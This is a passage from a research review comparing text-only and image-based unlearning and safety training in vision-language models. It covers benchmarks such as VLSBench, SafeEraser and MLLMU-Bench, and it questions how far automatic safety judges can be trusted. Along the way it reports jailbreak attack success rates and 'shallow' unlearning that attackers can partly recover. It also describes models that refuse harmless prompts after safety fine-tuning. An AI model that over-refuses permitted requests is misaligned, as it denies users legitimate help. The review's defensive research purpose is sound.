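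Most of the methods in the VLSBench table are safety training rather than unlearning. They teach the model to give or prefer safe answers, and plain fine-tuning does nothing to push it away from harmful ones. The exception is safe-unlearning, which combines negative preference optimisation on harmful answers with training on safe answers and ordinary ones. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 5 points, about a third of the gain from image fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues give no VLSBench score for the method that Chakraborty and colleagues used, so the original claim has not been tested directly on this benchmark.

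### Why the leak-free questions are harder

Chakraborty and colleagues attributed transfer to harmful answers reading the same whether the request came as text or as an image. On VLSBench, unsafe answers often don't read as harmful. In Hu and colleagues' check, the text-only version of Llama Guard 3 caught none of the 100 unsafe answers. If a classifier trained to spot harmful text doesn't flag a question and its answer, unlearning harmful-sounding answers is unlikely to prevent a language model from giving that answer.

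So VLSBench items differ from the text training data in more than modality. The questions in PKU-SafeRLHF are openly harmful, while those in VLSBench become risky only in combination with a scene. To separate the difficulty of spotting this indirect risk from that of handling images, Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 200 items with short written captions. Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16% to 22.5%, but InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17% to 11.5%. Two language models without vision, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 22% and 33.5% with the captions. Some captions may have left out the dangerous detail, but the low scores suggest that much of the difficulty would remain if the whole prompt were text.

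LLaVA can also recognise more of these risks than its scores after training suggest. On 500 items, the researchers told LLaVA-1.5-7B to analyse the image first, judge whether the request was safe, and refuse with a warning if it was not. The safety rate rose from 6.6% to 44.5%, a higher rate than any training method achieved on the full set.

High scores on VLSBench can also result from excessive refusal. Every item is harmful, so a model that refuses or warns about everything would score 100%. Image fine-tuning gave Qwen2-VL-7B the best safety rate, 78.4%, but cut its score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, from 53.8 to 30.3. Text fine-tuning cut it to 46.5. Excessive refusal could account for some of that loss. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning on VLGuard raised a newer Qwen model's refusal rate on harmless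 prompts from 21% to 95%.

VLGuard may encourage such behaviour because its images give away the labels. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on coarse colour statistics of the images. It separated safe from unsafe VLGuard items with a score of 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All five test sets they examined had an image shortcut of this kind.

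Their remedy is to pair a safe scene and a hazardous one with two requests each, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe, so a model needs both the text and the image to identify the unsafe case. Unlike VLSBench, a test like this could show whether text-only training teaches a model to combine text and images or merely makes it more cautious.

### Unlearning with images can still target the words

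*SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for unlearning harmful knowledge from LLaVA-1.5, with 3,000 images and 28,800 question-answer pairs. Every forget example has an image, a question and a harmful answer. The researchers did not train any version on text alone, so the study does not isolate the effect of the forget data's modality. All their main results are M→M.

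The researchers did, however, run a useful check on what the models had learned. After refusal training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 0.1% of new test items, down from 64.5%, and refused nearly all of them. The researchers then paired questions from the forget set with harmless images, and the model refused every one. They conclude that it had forgotten the prompts rather than the harmful knowledge. The model had learned to react to the words, even though every training example included an image.

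Some of these refusals were reasonable. Some of the sample questions ask for remarks that would hurt the people in the picture, or for a way to counterfeit the object shown. Such requests are objectionable with any picture, so they probably leak by Hu and colleagues' definition, even though Chen and colleagues tried to avoid leakage. When Chen and colleagues added harmless images to the training data, paired with the same questions and the original model's answers, the refusal rate on such pairs fell from 100% to 30%.

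*Safety Mirage* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary safety fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on images and text learned to associate refusal with superficial features of the wording, so training on images does not guarantee that a model takes them into account. Changing a single word could make the models answer a harmful request, and they also refused harmless questions. *Safety Mirage* proposes unlearning as a remedy, and it reduced both faults. However, *SafeEraser* suggests that unlearning can also teach a model to rely on wording if the forget set keeps reusing similar questions.

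### The collapse in replication

When Hu and colleagues repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' text-only unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model answered 95% to 100% of items safely on the three leaky tests, but it lost most of its other abilities. It scored 0 on MM-Vet and on both parts of MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about images. On two multiple-choice tests, its score fell from 36.4% to 24.2% (MMMU) and from 33.7% to 17.8% (MMStar), no better than guessing among four options. Hu and colleagues also noticed that the model kept repeating itself. Chakraborty and colleagues had found that accuracy on VQA-v2 stayed intact.

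The format of the tests can't explain the disagreement. MME's answers are even shorter than VQA-v2's, and a model that answered its questions at random would still earn points.

The training differed much more. Chakraborty and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices for 1,000 steps of two examples each. Hu and colleagues updated every weight over three passes through a set with 2,000 harmful questions, so their model was trained on about three times as many harmful examples and far more of its weights could change. Both teams used the same coefficient for the gradient-ascent term, and longer training with that term makes a collapse more likely.

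Two other results point to gradient ascent as a main cause:

- Safe-unlearning used the same data in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but its loss weakens as the model forgets. LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score fell only from 29.8 to 26.7.
- Chen and colleagues used LoRA and still saw severe damage after seven passes. Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on seven visual tests from 64.4 to 37.7. Refusal training, which has no gradient ascent, left it at 63.7.

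LoRA alone evidently does not prevent a collapse. The light training in the original experiment may have mattered just as much, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

The collapse also undermines the replicated model's safety scores, because a model that repeats itself gives no harmful advice and a judge may well count its output as safe. The fine-tuned models provide better evidence for text-only training on the leaky tests because they stayed useful.

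Unlearning can damage a model even when its test scores stay about the same. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to make LLaVA-1.5-7B unlearn the harmful examples in *SafeEraser*. They then wrote harmless prompts that share a structure or a turn of phrase with the forget set, such as requests for step-by-step instructions. Scores on standard visual tests fell modestly, but GPT-4o's ratings of answers to the new prompts fell by more than half. That may be why Chakraborty and colleagues' model kept its VQA-v2 accuracy while its longer answers got worse.

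### Newer models on leak-free tests

In Hu and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4o scored 21% on VLSBench and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50%. More recent models do better when the danger in a picture is plain. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed ten models pictures of harmful activities with the same neutral request to list the steps for performing the activity. Refusal rates ranged from 10% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93% for Qwen3.5-9B, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89% of the time. When the image displayed the harmful request as text, all ten models refused more often, between 62% and 100% of the time. Results on images of text therefore still overstate how safe a model is with pictures.

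Models still struggle with scenes where the risk is less obvious. *Reading Scene States* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 375 image-question pairs where the risk lies in the state of the scene. The models gave harmful help on 46% to 72% of the pairs.

Li and colleagues also found a reason to expect some transfer from text. They used only written requests to locate about 88 neurons per model that drive refusal, less than 0.01% of the total. Setting these neurons to their average activity on safe prompts reduced refusals under every image condition. Doing the same to the few neurons they found using pictures had no consistent effect. Refusing a harmful picture depends partly on the same neurons as refusing a harmful sentence, and text-only training can affect those neurons.

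None of these experiments unlearned anything from text. The closest recent result on training comes from *SEA-Guard* (2026), a family of safety classifiers trained only on text. The 12-billion-parameter version outperformed Gemma 3 12B, the model it started from, on every image-text safety test in the comparison. But unlearning requires more than labeling content as safe or unsafe, because the model has to stop producing the targeted content.

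## Harmful content in three model designs, tested in both directions

Chakraborty and colleagues tested only whether unlearning transfers from text to images, mostly on LLaVA. Balaji and colleagues tested both directions on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. After text-only unlearning, all three models refused more than 95% of harmful requests shown as images. After unlearning with images, InstructBLIP refused nearly all typed harmful requests, but LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 40% of them and IDEFICS failed to refuse 32%.

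Balaji and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers better from text to images than from images to text. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with UNLINK-VL for facts about real people and things. The conclusion about harmful content is also less certain than it seems, because the tests for the two directions were very different. Models unlearned on text did worse on a more varied set of images than models unlearned on images did on typed requests.

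### Results in both directions

Both directions used the same three-term loss and the same 1,000 steps of training on LoRA matrices in the language model. The data differed:

- For text-only unlearning, the forget set was 1,500 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the normal examples were 617 questions from TruthfulQA. The image test was FigStep's 500 images of written requests.
- For image unlearning, the forget set was 1,500 items from JailBreakV, and the normal examples were 1,500 questions about photographs from VQA-v2. No existing set suited the text test, so the researchers picked 12 harmful topics that occur in the image data and wrote six typed requests on each, 72 in all. Some ask directly, while others use an academic, indirect or fictional framing.

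Matching the topics was a sensible precaution, because if the model answers a typed request on a topic it never unlearned, the answer is not evidence for or against transfer.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after unlearning. In each pair, the first number is the share of answers that contain none of 28 refusal phrases, and the second is the share that the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled unsafe.

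| Unlearned from | Tested on | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Typed requests (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 58.0/10.7 → 2.0/0.0 | 88.7/22.5 → 7.4/1.1 | 87.5/32.8 → 4.1/0.3 |
| Text | Images of text (FigStep) | 85.6/33.8 → 0.9/0.4 | 96.6/12.4 → 4.4/0.0 | 92.6/0.3 → 0.0/0.0 |
| Images | Text with images (JailBreakV) | 64.1/51.1 → 0.3/2.4 | 90.1/26.9 → 0.7/1.2 | 76.5/28.5 → 0.0/7.9 |
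| Images | Typed requests (72 items) | 73.6/36.1 → 40.3/13.9 | 95.2/15.3 → 3.1/2.8 | 100/31.9 → 31.9/9.7 |

The text-to-image result is clear on both measures for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, but mostly uninformative for IDEFICS. Before unlearning, IDEFICS did not refuse the FigStep requests, yet the classifier flagged only 0.3% of its answers, so there was almost no harmful output to remove. IDEFICS probably read the images too poorly to carry out the requests, since it answered only 24% of VQA-v2 questions correctly, compared with 76% for LLaVA.

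The text-unlearned models might also have started to refuse harmless images. Balaji and colleagues checked the models' usefulness only on TruthfulQA, which has no images. The original models scored between 3% and 10.5% on it, so the scores had little room to fall after unlearning. Refusal of harmless images is less of a concern for LLaVA, because Chakraborty and colleagues used nearly the same procedure and found its accuracy on VQA-v2 intact.

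Unlearning on images cut LLaVA's rate of harmful responses to typed requests by 45% relative to its starting value as measured by the word list, and by 61% as measured by the classifier. For image inputs, both measures fell by more than 95%. Some of the forgetting therefore transferred to text, but much less than in InstructBLIP.

These rates are based on few answers. LLaVA's 13.9% is 10 of the 72 requests, IDEFICS's 9.7% is 7, and InstructBLIP's 2.8% is 2. The 95% confidence intervals are about 8% to 24% for LLaVA and about 5% to 19% for IDEFICS, so the classifier's results are too imprecise to rank these two models. The true uncertainty is larger because the six requests on each topic are not independent.

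The training data may explain part of LLaVA's weaker transfer. Most JailBreakV prompts are text jailbreaks, many of them long, whereas the normal examples from VQA-v2 are short questions. A typed request such as "How do you build a bomb?" is also a short question, so a model that had learned to separate harmful from normal prompts by their format, the shortcut Yao and colleagues warned about, would answer it. The typed requests also vary in how harmful they are. One asks about materials for controlled demolition in mining, which a model could answer without helping an attacker. In FigStep, by contrast, every request has the same layout, so a model can respond to all 500 in the same way.

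### More varied images of text, and real pictures

FigStep contains only images of text, which test the easier kind of transfer. To see how far even this kind of transfer extends, Balaji and colleagues made a more varied set of images of text on topics that match the forget set. They then tested the text-unlearned models on it without further training.

After unlearning, LLaVA failed to refuse 69% of the requests, IDEFICS 64% and InstructBLIP 58%. The classifier judged 16% of LLaVA's answers unsafe, 39% of IDEFICS's and 19% of InstructBLIP's. All of these rates are higher than those for typed requests after image unlearning. Anyone who compared the two directions using this set instead of FigStep would conclude that forgetting transfers better from images to text.

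Balaji and colleagues call the unlearning shallow, meaning that it suppresses the behaviour rather than removing it, and the unsafe answers support this. But their claim that attackers recover 58–69% of the suppressed behaviour is too strong, because those figures count every answer without a refusal phrase, including nonsense.

There are also no rates for the original models on these images, so the remaining benefit of unlearning is unknown. The researchers didn't test the same requests as typed text either. If the typed versions had succeeded just as often, the wording would explain the results, not the image. The size of the set is also uncertain, because the published rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of the stated 90 images.

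With real pictures, the evidence for transfer is weaker. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of seven kinds of toxic content, including guns, knives, alcohol and blood. They asked models to describe the toxic content in each picture and, separately, in a caption with the same meaning. LLaVA-1.6 refused for 12% to 52% of the captions, depending on the kind of content, but for at most 2% of the pictures. After unlearning with the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, the model refused for 4% to 21% of the pictures.

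That is an improvement, but a small one compared with the results on FigStep. The comparison is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues describe the method as text unlearning but label it "Unlearn-FigS", which suggests the version that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on FigStep's images. A low refusal rate here may also be partly appropriate, since describing a picture of a cigarette does no obvious harm.

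### Which part of the model has to change

Balaji and colleagues repeated the image unlearning with the trainable LoRA matrices attached to different parts of each model. The table gives the word-list rate on JailBreakV, then on the 72 typed requests.

| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 / 73.6 | 90.1 / 95.2 | 76.5 / 100 |
| Image encoder | 59.9 / 73.6 | 26.9 / 96.1 | 50.8 / 100 |
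| Connector | 41.3 / 73.6 | 83.3 / 100 | 3.5 / 100 |
| Language model | 0.3 / 44.4 | 0.4 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 4.2 |
| Connector and language model | 0.1 / 26.4 | 88.5 / 91.7 | 0.0 / 36.1 |

Only training that included the language model reduced harmful answers to typed requests. Balaji and colleagues infer that the representations behind harmful behaviour are in the language model. LLaVA and IDEFICS, however, are designed so that typed requests bypass the image encoder and the connector. Training only those parts therefore left the rates of harmful answers to typed requests unchanged, and would have done so wherever the models stored their harmful knowledge.

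On images, training only the connector of IDEFICS cut the rate on JailBreakV from 76.5% to 3.5%, but the model still answered every typed request. A developer who tested only with images would have thought it safe. The same training did little for InstructBLIP and moderately reduced LLaVA's rate. Balaji and colleagues attribute these differences to the connectors' capacity. They measured how much the LoRA matrices in each connector changed the model's weights, and the totals were 13 for LLaVA, 60 for InstructBLIP and 162 for IDEFICS. Capacity can't be the whole reason, since InstructBLIP's connector changed more than LLaVA's but its rate fell less.

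Two rows of the table also cast doubt on the main experiment. According to the paper's text, training InstructBLIP's connector along with its language model gives the same result as training the language model alone. But by the published numbers, this run failed, because the model still did not refuse 88.5% of JailBreakV prompts. It had forgotten little, so there was little forgetting to transfer.

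The run that trained only the language model used the same settings as the main experiment, so it serves as a replication. Its results for LLaVA and InstructBLIP are close to those of the main experiment. For IDEFICS, the word-list rate on typed requests is 4.2% instead of 31.9%, and the classifier's rate is 1.4% instead of 9.7%. IDEFICS therefore resembles LLaVA in one run and InstructBLIP in the other. With this much variation between runs, one run per model is not enough to tell the designs apart.

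### Whether the connector explains the differences

Balaji and colleagues attribute the image-to-text results to how each connector joins images to words. They argue that InstructBLIP's narrow Q-Former ties the two modalities closely, so unlearning from images also changes how the model handles text. LLaVA's language model can process image vectors and words separately, so changing one path may not affect the other. IDEFICS also joins the modalities closely, but in layers spread through the whole model, so the training signal in any one layer is weak.

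The weak signal was meant to explain IDEFICS's partial transfer in the main experiment. But the paper describes IDEFICS's transfer in the second run as about as strong as InstructBLIP's, which leaves nothing for the weak signal to explain there.

More broadly, comparing the three models can't isolate the effect of the connector, because their image encoders and training also differ. LLaVA and InstructBLIP use the language model Vicuna, while IDEFICS uses an earlier LLaMA model. Most importantly, only LLaVA's language model was trained on images before the unlearning, while the other two stayed frozen.

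This difference in training could produce the same pattern even if the connector's shape has no effect. If a frozen language model processes images with the mechanisms it developed for text, then unlearning from images has to change those mechanisms, which also affects how the model responds to typed requests. LLaVA's language model was not frozen, so it could have developed separate mechanisms for images. A fair test would train LLaVA with and without its language model frozen and compare the transfer, but nobody has yet reported one.

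Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that a Q-Former doesn't always tie text and images closely. They tested InstructBLIP before any unlearning. It refused between 7% and 39% of toxic captions but at most 1.3% of the matching pictures, a gap as wide as LLaVA-1.6's, so its refusals did not carry over to pictures despite the narrow connector. These refusals came from earlier safety training, and the test concerned transfer from text to images, so the result doesn't contradict those of Balaji and colleagues. It does suggest that knowing the connector isn't enough to predict what will transfer.

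### Refusing images with little internal change

Balaji and colleagues added up the weight changes in each layer to see where unlearning had altered the models. Text and image unlearning changed similar layers, mostly the last eight of 32. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.55 for LLaVA and 0.71 for IDEFICS. The location of the changes therefore can't explain why transfer was strong in one direction and weak in the other.

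They then compared the models' internal activations before and after unlearning, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ hold the activations of the original model for one input, and each row of $Y$ those of the unlearned model for the same input, both after subtracting the average row. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

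where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the inputs have kept the same arrangement relative to one another, and lower values mean that unlearning has rearranged them. The researchers used 100 inputs of each of four types: harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images.

In the early and middle layers, CKA stayed close to 1 in all the models. It fell in the last layers, most sharply for harmful inputs in the modality used for unlearning. In five of the six combinations of model and direction, transfer was stronger when CKA fell more in the other modality. The exception was LLaVA after text-only unlearning. Its word-list rate on images fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA for harmful images was still 0.95.

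Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning barely changed how LLaVA represents harmful images. They think it moved a boundary near the output, shared by images and text, that separates answering from refusing. This would fit the later recovery of harmful answers, because a model whose internal representation of a request is intact still has most of what it needs to answer.

However, CKA can miss a uniform push towards refusal. It subtracts the average, so adding the same vector to the activations of every harmful image would leave its value at exactly 1. A CKA of 0.95 shows that harmful images kept their arrangement relative to one another, but the whole group may still have shifted. Comparing the average activation before and after unlearning would help show whether it did.

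### Choosing which parts to train: CrossInf

Balaji and colleagues also propose a method, CrossInf, to make forgetting in one modality carry over to the other. It rests on the idea that some parts of the model matter more for both modalities than others, and that unlearning should concentrate on those. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the model into blocks. A block is one trainable module in one layer, such as the query projection in layer 15.
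2. For each block, compute the gradient of the loss on examples from the forget set and on a small probe set in the other modality. The experiments used 100 forget examples and 50 probes. A gradient shows how a change in the weights would affect the loss. CrossInf keeps only two numbers for each example, the sizes of the gradients for the two LoRA matrices in the block.
3. Combine these numbers into a score for the block.
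4. Select the blocks with the highest scores, freeze the others, and run ordinary unlearning on the forget set.

Let $G_f$ be the table of gradient sizes for the $n_f$ forget examples in block $b$, with one row per example, and $G_{\text{cross}}$ the same for the probes. The score $S_b$ is

$$\text{IF}_b = -G_{\text{cross}}\, C^{-1} G_f^\top, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{n_f} G_f^\top G_f + \lambda I, \qquad S_b = \sum_{i,j} \left|\text{IF}_b[i,j]\right|$$

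Each entry of $\text{IF}_b$ estimates how strongly training on one forget example would affect one probe through this block. The matrix $C$ corrects for blocks where the forget gradients are large in general, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps it invertible. The probes only help choose the blocks, and the model never trains on them. A developer still needs a few dozen harmful examples in the second modality, far fewer than in a full forget set. Scoring takes under two minutes.

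The score uses the size of the gradients and ignores their direction, so it doesn't distinguish two examples that push the weights in opposite directions from two that push them in the same direction. A high score means that a block matters to both modalities, but it doesn't guarantee that unlearning in one will reduce harmful answers in the other.

The table compares standard unlearning with CrossInf, again by word-list rate and classifier rate. The researchers say they settled on training 50% of the blocks in LLaVA and 30% in the other two models. But their headline results for the varied images of text use whichever share gave the lowest word-list rate on that same test. The last column gives the rates for the 50% and 30% shares.

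| Model | Typed requests, standard | Typed requests, CrossInf | Varied images, standard | Varied images, CrossInf at best share | Varied images, CrossInf at settled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.3 / 13.9 | 43.1 / 1.4 | 69.2 / 16.3 | 47.1 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.1 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 0.0 | 57.7 / 19.2 | 13.5 / 0.0 | 63.5 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 31.9 / 9.7 | 27.8 / 0.0 | 64.4 / 39.4 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 22.1 / 0.0 |

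Measured by the classifier, CrossInf nearly eliminates harmful answers everywhere. LLaVA's unsafe answers to typed requests drop from 10 to 1. Measured by the word list, LLaVA's rate of harmful answers to the same requests barely changes. By that measure, at the settled shares, only IDEFICS improves much on the varied images, and InstructBLIP gets slightly worse.

Balaji and colleagues explain the disagreement with sample answers from LLaVA. In one, the model repeatedly says it doesn't know, and in another it repeats the question seven times. These answers contain no refusal phrase, so the word list counts them as successful attacks, though they give an attacker nothing. If they are typical, the classifier is right about safety here. But they also show that LLaVA often breaks down on these requests instead of refusing them, as it did when Hu and colleagues repeated the original text-only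 method. VQA-v2, the usefulness test in this experiment, would hardly detect this problem.

The researchers did not compare their method with training an equal number of randomly chosen blocks, so the gains could come from training fewer blocks, regardless of which ones. The reported gain in usefulness for IDEFICS is also doubtful. Its VQA-v2 accuracy was 11.5% after standard unlearning and 31.7% with CrossInf, but the second run of standard unlearning scored 28.5%.

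*Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses images more directly. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on harmful memes, measuring accuracy on the memes to be forgotten. Unlearning the language model from text often lowered this accuracy on text questions, but the models recovered much of it when they also saw the image. The paper proposes a preparation stage that unlearns from text, tests the result with images, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of text-only unlearning works better on images. On InternVL3 and one set of memes, this reduced accuracy with images to 18%, compared with 64–77% for three standard methods that trained on the images directly. The preparation needs image data for both the forget and the retain set, so it saves less data collection than CrossInf.

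### How far to trust the automatic judges

CrossInf's advantage depends largely on Llama Guard 4's classifications, so it matters how many unsafe answers the classifier misses. Balaji and colleagues had three people label samples of answers without knowing which model or condition produced them. Each person labelled 250 answers, including 175 that all three labelled. Their labels confirmed the overall effect, with unlearning reducing the share of unsafe answers by 36 percentage points, pooled over models and tests.

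The human labels also show how often each automatic measure was wrong. Of the answers that the word list counted as successful attacks, people judged 69% unsafe, and the list caught 72% of all unsafe answers. Of the answers that Llama Guard 4 flagged, 90% were unsafe, but it caught only 51% of all unsafe answers. It missed 74% of the unsafe answers from unlearned models. According to the researchers, these models often comply partially or subtly, which the classifier overlooks.

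If Llama Guard 4 detects only about a quarter of the unsafe answers, a true rate of 4% appears as roughly 1%. The text-to-image result on FigStep still holds, because the rates measured with the word list are also below 5%. CrossInf's results on typed requests are less certain, because only the classifier shows a clear gain.

The human labels are also somewhat uncertain. Balaji and colleagues report an agreement of 0.77 among the three labelers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the agreement between each pair was only 0.54 or 0.55. These two statistics are normally close for the same labels, so the true agreement may be lower than 0.77.

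Llama Guard 4 probably misses more unsafe answers when a request includes an image. According to Meta's model card, reproduced by NVIDIA and in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the classifier found 69% of unsafe answers in English text and 41% when the prompt contained one image. This favours the text-to-image direction, which uses images in the final test, over the image-to-text direction, which uses typed requests.

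A different judge would not necessarily be better. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Llama Guard agreed with people on 102 of 132 clear-cut answers, and GPT-4o agreed on 103. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judges against 6,442 human-verified labels from adversarial tests and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Those judges tended to overestimate how often attacks succeeded, whereas Llama Guard 4 underestimated it after unlearning.

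Word lists have no consistent bias either. The list in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, as well as most of the softly worded refusals. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, a language model judge missed 3 unsafe answers in a sample of 500 but wrongly flagged 43 safe ones, all of which began with a clear refusal and then discussed the danger.

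The errors depend on the judge and on how the tested model phrases its answers, so no fixed correction can turn an automatic rate into a true one. People could have read all 216 answers given after unlearning in the image-to-text test (72 requests to each of three models), since the three volunteers labelled 400 different answers in total.

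## Fictitious people: the result depends on how the question is asked

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests as a category, but forgetting one person requires it to distinguish that person from everyone else. To study this, researchers invent people. They train a model on a set of profiles with faces, make it unlearn some of them (the forget set), and check what it retains about the rest. Since the people don't exist, everything the model has learned about them comes from this training. Researchers can also train the ideal comparison model, one trained without the forget set.

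In the best-known of these tests, text-only unlearning looks weaker than image unlearning when the model answers multiple-choice questions about a picture, but stronger when it writes its own answers. Much of that apparent strength may come from general damage to the model's ability to answer.

### Text-only and multimodal unlearning in MLLMU-Bench

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, used GPT-4o to write 500 profiles for computer-generated faces. Carlos Solano, for example, is a marine biologist in San Diego who has a turtle called Shelly. The profiles also include private details such as salaries and medical conditions. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 500 profiles, then unlearned 5% (25 people), 10% or 15% of them. Another 153 profiles describe real celebrities, who are not unlearned and help test whether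 unlearning damages other knowledge.

The questions are multiple-choice, free-answer or fill-in-the-blank, and half of them come with the person's picture. Liu, Dou and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 25 profiles once with text alone and once with text and pictures. The table shows which run caused more forgetting.

| Question format | Asked with a picture | Asked in text only |
|---|---|---|
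| Multiple choice | Multimodal training | Text-only training |
| Free answer | Text-only training | Text-only training |
| Fill in the blank | Text-only training | Text-only training |

On multiple-choice questions, each version was best at forgetting in the modality it had trained on, as one would expect if forgetting transfers only partly. In the other two formats, the version trained only on text forgot more, even when the question came with a picture. The researchers saw a similar pattern with other unlearning methods and larger forget sets.

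After text-only unlearning, the model gave worse free-form answers about retained people and celebrities than after multimodal unlearning, and it collapsed sooner, even after careful tuning. Liu, Dou and colleagues therefore advise against relying on text alone, although it scored better on most of their tests of forgetting.

The advantage of multimodal training on picture questions should also be treated with some caution. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticised the common practice of testing a model on the same items it unlearned from. A model can stop answering about one photograph and still recognise the person in another. They compared forgetting on training items with forgetting on new items about the same subjects, and the gap was much larger after unlearning from images than from text. Testing on the training items therefore overstates forgetting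 more for image unlearning than for text-only unlearning.

MLLMU-Bench partly avoids this problem. It has a second set of questions about the forgotten people, with reworded text and faces that an image generator has turned to new angles. Multimodal training kept its advantage on this set. But turning a generated face to a new angle is a smaller change than using a different photograph, and the benchmark has no second set for the people to be retained.

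### Forgetting or general damage

A loss of accuracy counts as forgetting only if it is larger for the people in the forget set than for everyone else. The published results for gradient ascent with pictures fail this test. The table gives LLaVA's scores before and after unlearning in the 5% setting. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference answer. The factual score is GPT-4o's rating from 1 to 10.

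| Measure | 25 people to forget | 475 people to keep | 153 celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 51.7% → 44.4% | 46.1% → 39.1% | 51.8% → 45.6% |
| ROUGE-L, free answers | 0.645 → 0.485 | 0.632 → 0.495 | 0.479 → 0.414 |
| Factual score, free answers | 6.78 → 3.38 | 6.41 → 2.97 | 5.47 → 3.42 |
| Fill in the blank | 25.8% → 17.2% | 27.8% → 19.0% | 17.4% → 8.7% |

The model lost about as much on the people it was supposed to keep as on those it was supposed to forget. Its score on fill-in-the-blank questions about celebrities fell by half, a larger relative loss than for the forget set. The multiple-choice figures for retained people may contain a copying error, because the paper gives the same accuracies for another model, Idefics2-8B, before unlearning and after gradient ascent. The figures for LLaVA in the 10% setting don't have this problem and show the same pattern, with losses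 of 5.3 points on forgotten people and 4.8 on retained ones.

These results come from the multimodal version, which has a smaller drop on the forget set than the text-only version. If text-only training damages retained knowledge even more, its larger drop on the forget set can't be taken as targeted forgetting. A fairer comparison would stop each version once its performance on retained people had fallen by the same amount, then compare their drops on the forget set.

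The question format affects how much this damage matters. A model that can barely write a sentence may still choose between four options, but its free-form answers will score badly whatever it knows. Asked about the hobby of a woman it should have remembered, LLaVA answered "1000000" after gradient ascent. Idefics2 filled the blank for Carlos Solano's pet with "dogggggg", which the researchers labelled "unlearned". They note that unlearned models usually fail to follow the fill-in-the-blank instruction, and suggest that text-only training disrupts instruction following in general. That would explain the results even if forgetting did not transfer from text to images.

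In one of the subtler errors, Idefics2 answered that a woman in the retain set had studied at the University of British Columbia instead of Cambridge. She lives in Vancouver, where that university is, so the model seems to have kept her place of residence and used it to guess. If she were in the forget set, this answer would count as forgetting even though it draws on her profile.

The fill-in-the-blank test may also be a poor test of transfer to pictures because, according to the paper's description, each item supplies the person's name. The model could then go from the name to the fact as it would in a text question, with little need for the picture. Text-only training acts on exactly that step, so its success on these items would be weak evidence that it transfers to pictures. However, some printed examples refer only to "the person in the image", so it is unclear from the published description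 how many items could test transfer.

### Models that never learned the profiles

LLaVA's low scores before unlearning also weaken the evidence. After training on all 500 profiles, it filled in only about a quarter of the blanks correctly and answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing among four options would give 25%. If the model had learned little about a person, a low score after unlearning is weak evidence that unlearning removed anything.

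Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench and on FIUBench, a similar set of invented people. The trained model rarely reproduced key details such as names and jobs exactly. When given a picture and the start of a sentence that called for the person's name, it assigned the correct invented name a much lower probability than the original LLaVA assigned to the names of 20 public figures. Public figures are a high standard because they appear often in the model's training data, but the low exact-match scores don't depend on that comparison.

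Kwon and colleagues distinguish two types of question asked with a picture. A single-hop question also names the person, so the model only has to retrieve the fact. A multi-hop question leaves out the name, so the model must first recognise the person from the picture. Multi-hop questions are the useful type for testing transfer, because the model can answer single-hop questions from the words alone. Multi-hop questions are also harder to learn, and existing benchmarks train almost entirely on them.

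In small experiments with a single invented person, Kwon and colleagues found that raising the number of training questions from 20 to 200 greatly improved recall, though signs of overfitting appeared at 180. With the total held constant, performance on questions with and without the person's name was best when 70% of the training questions gave the name. They used this mix for their own benchmark, ReMem, which has only 20 people but 100 questions and 100 varied pictures for each.

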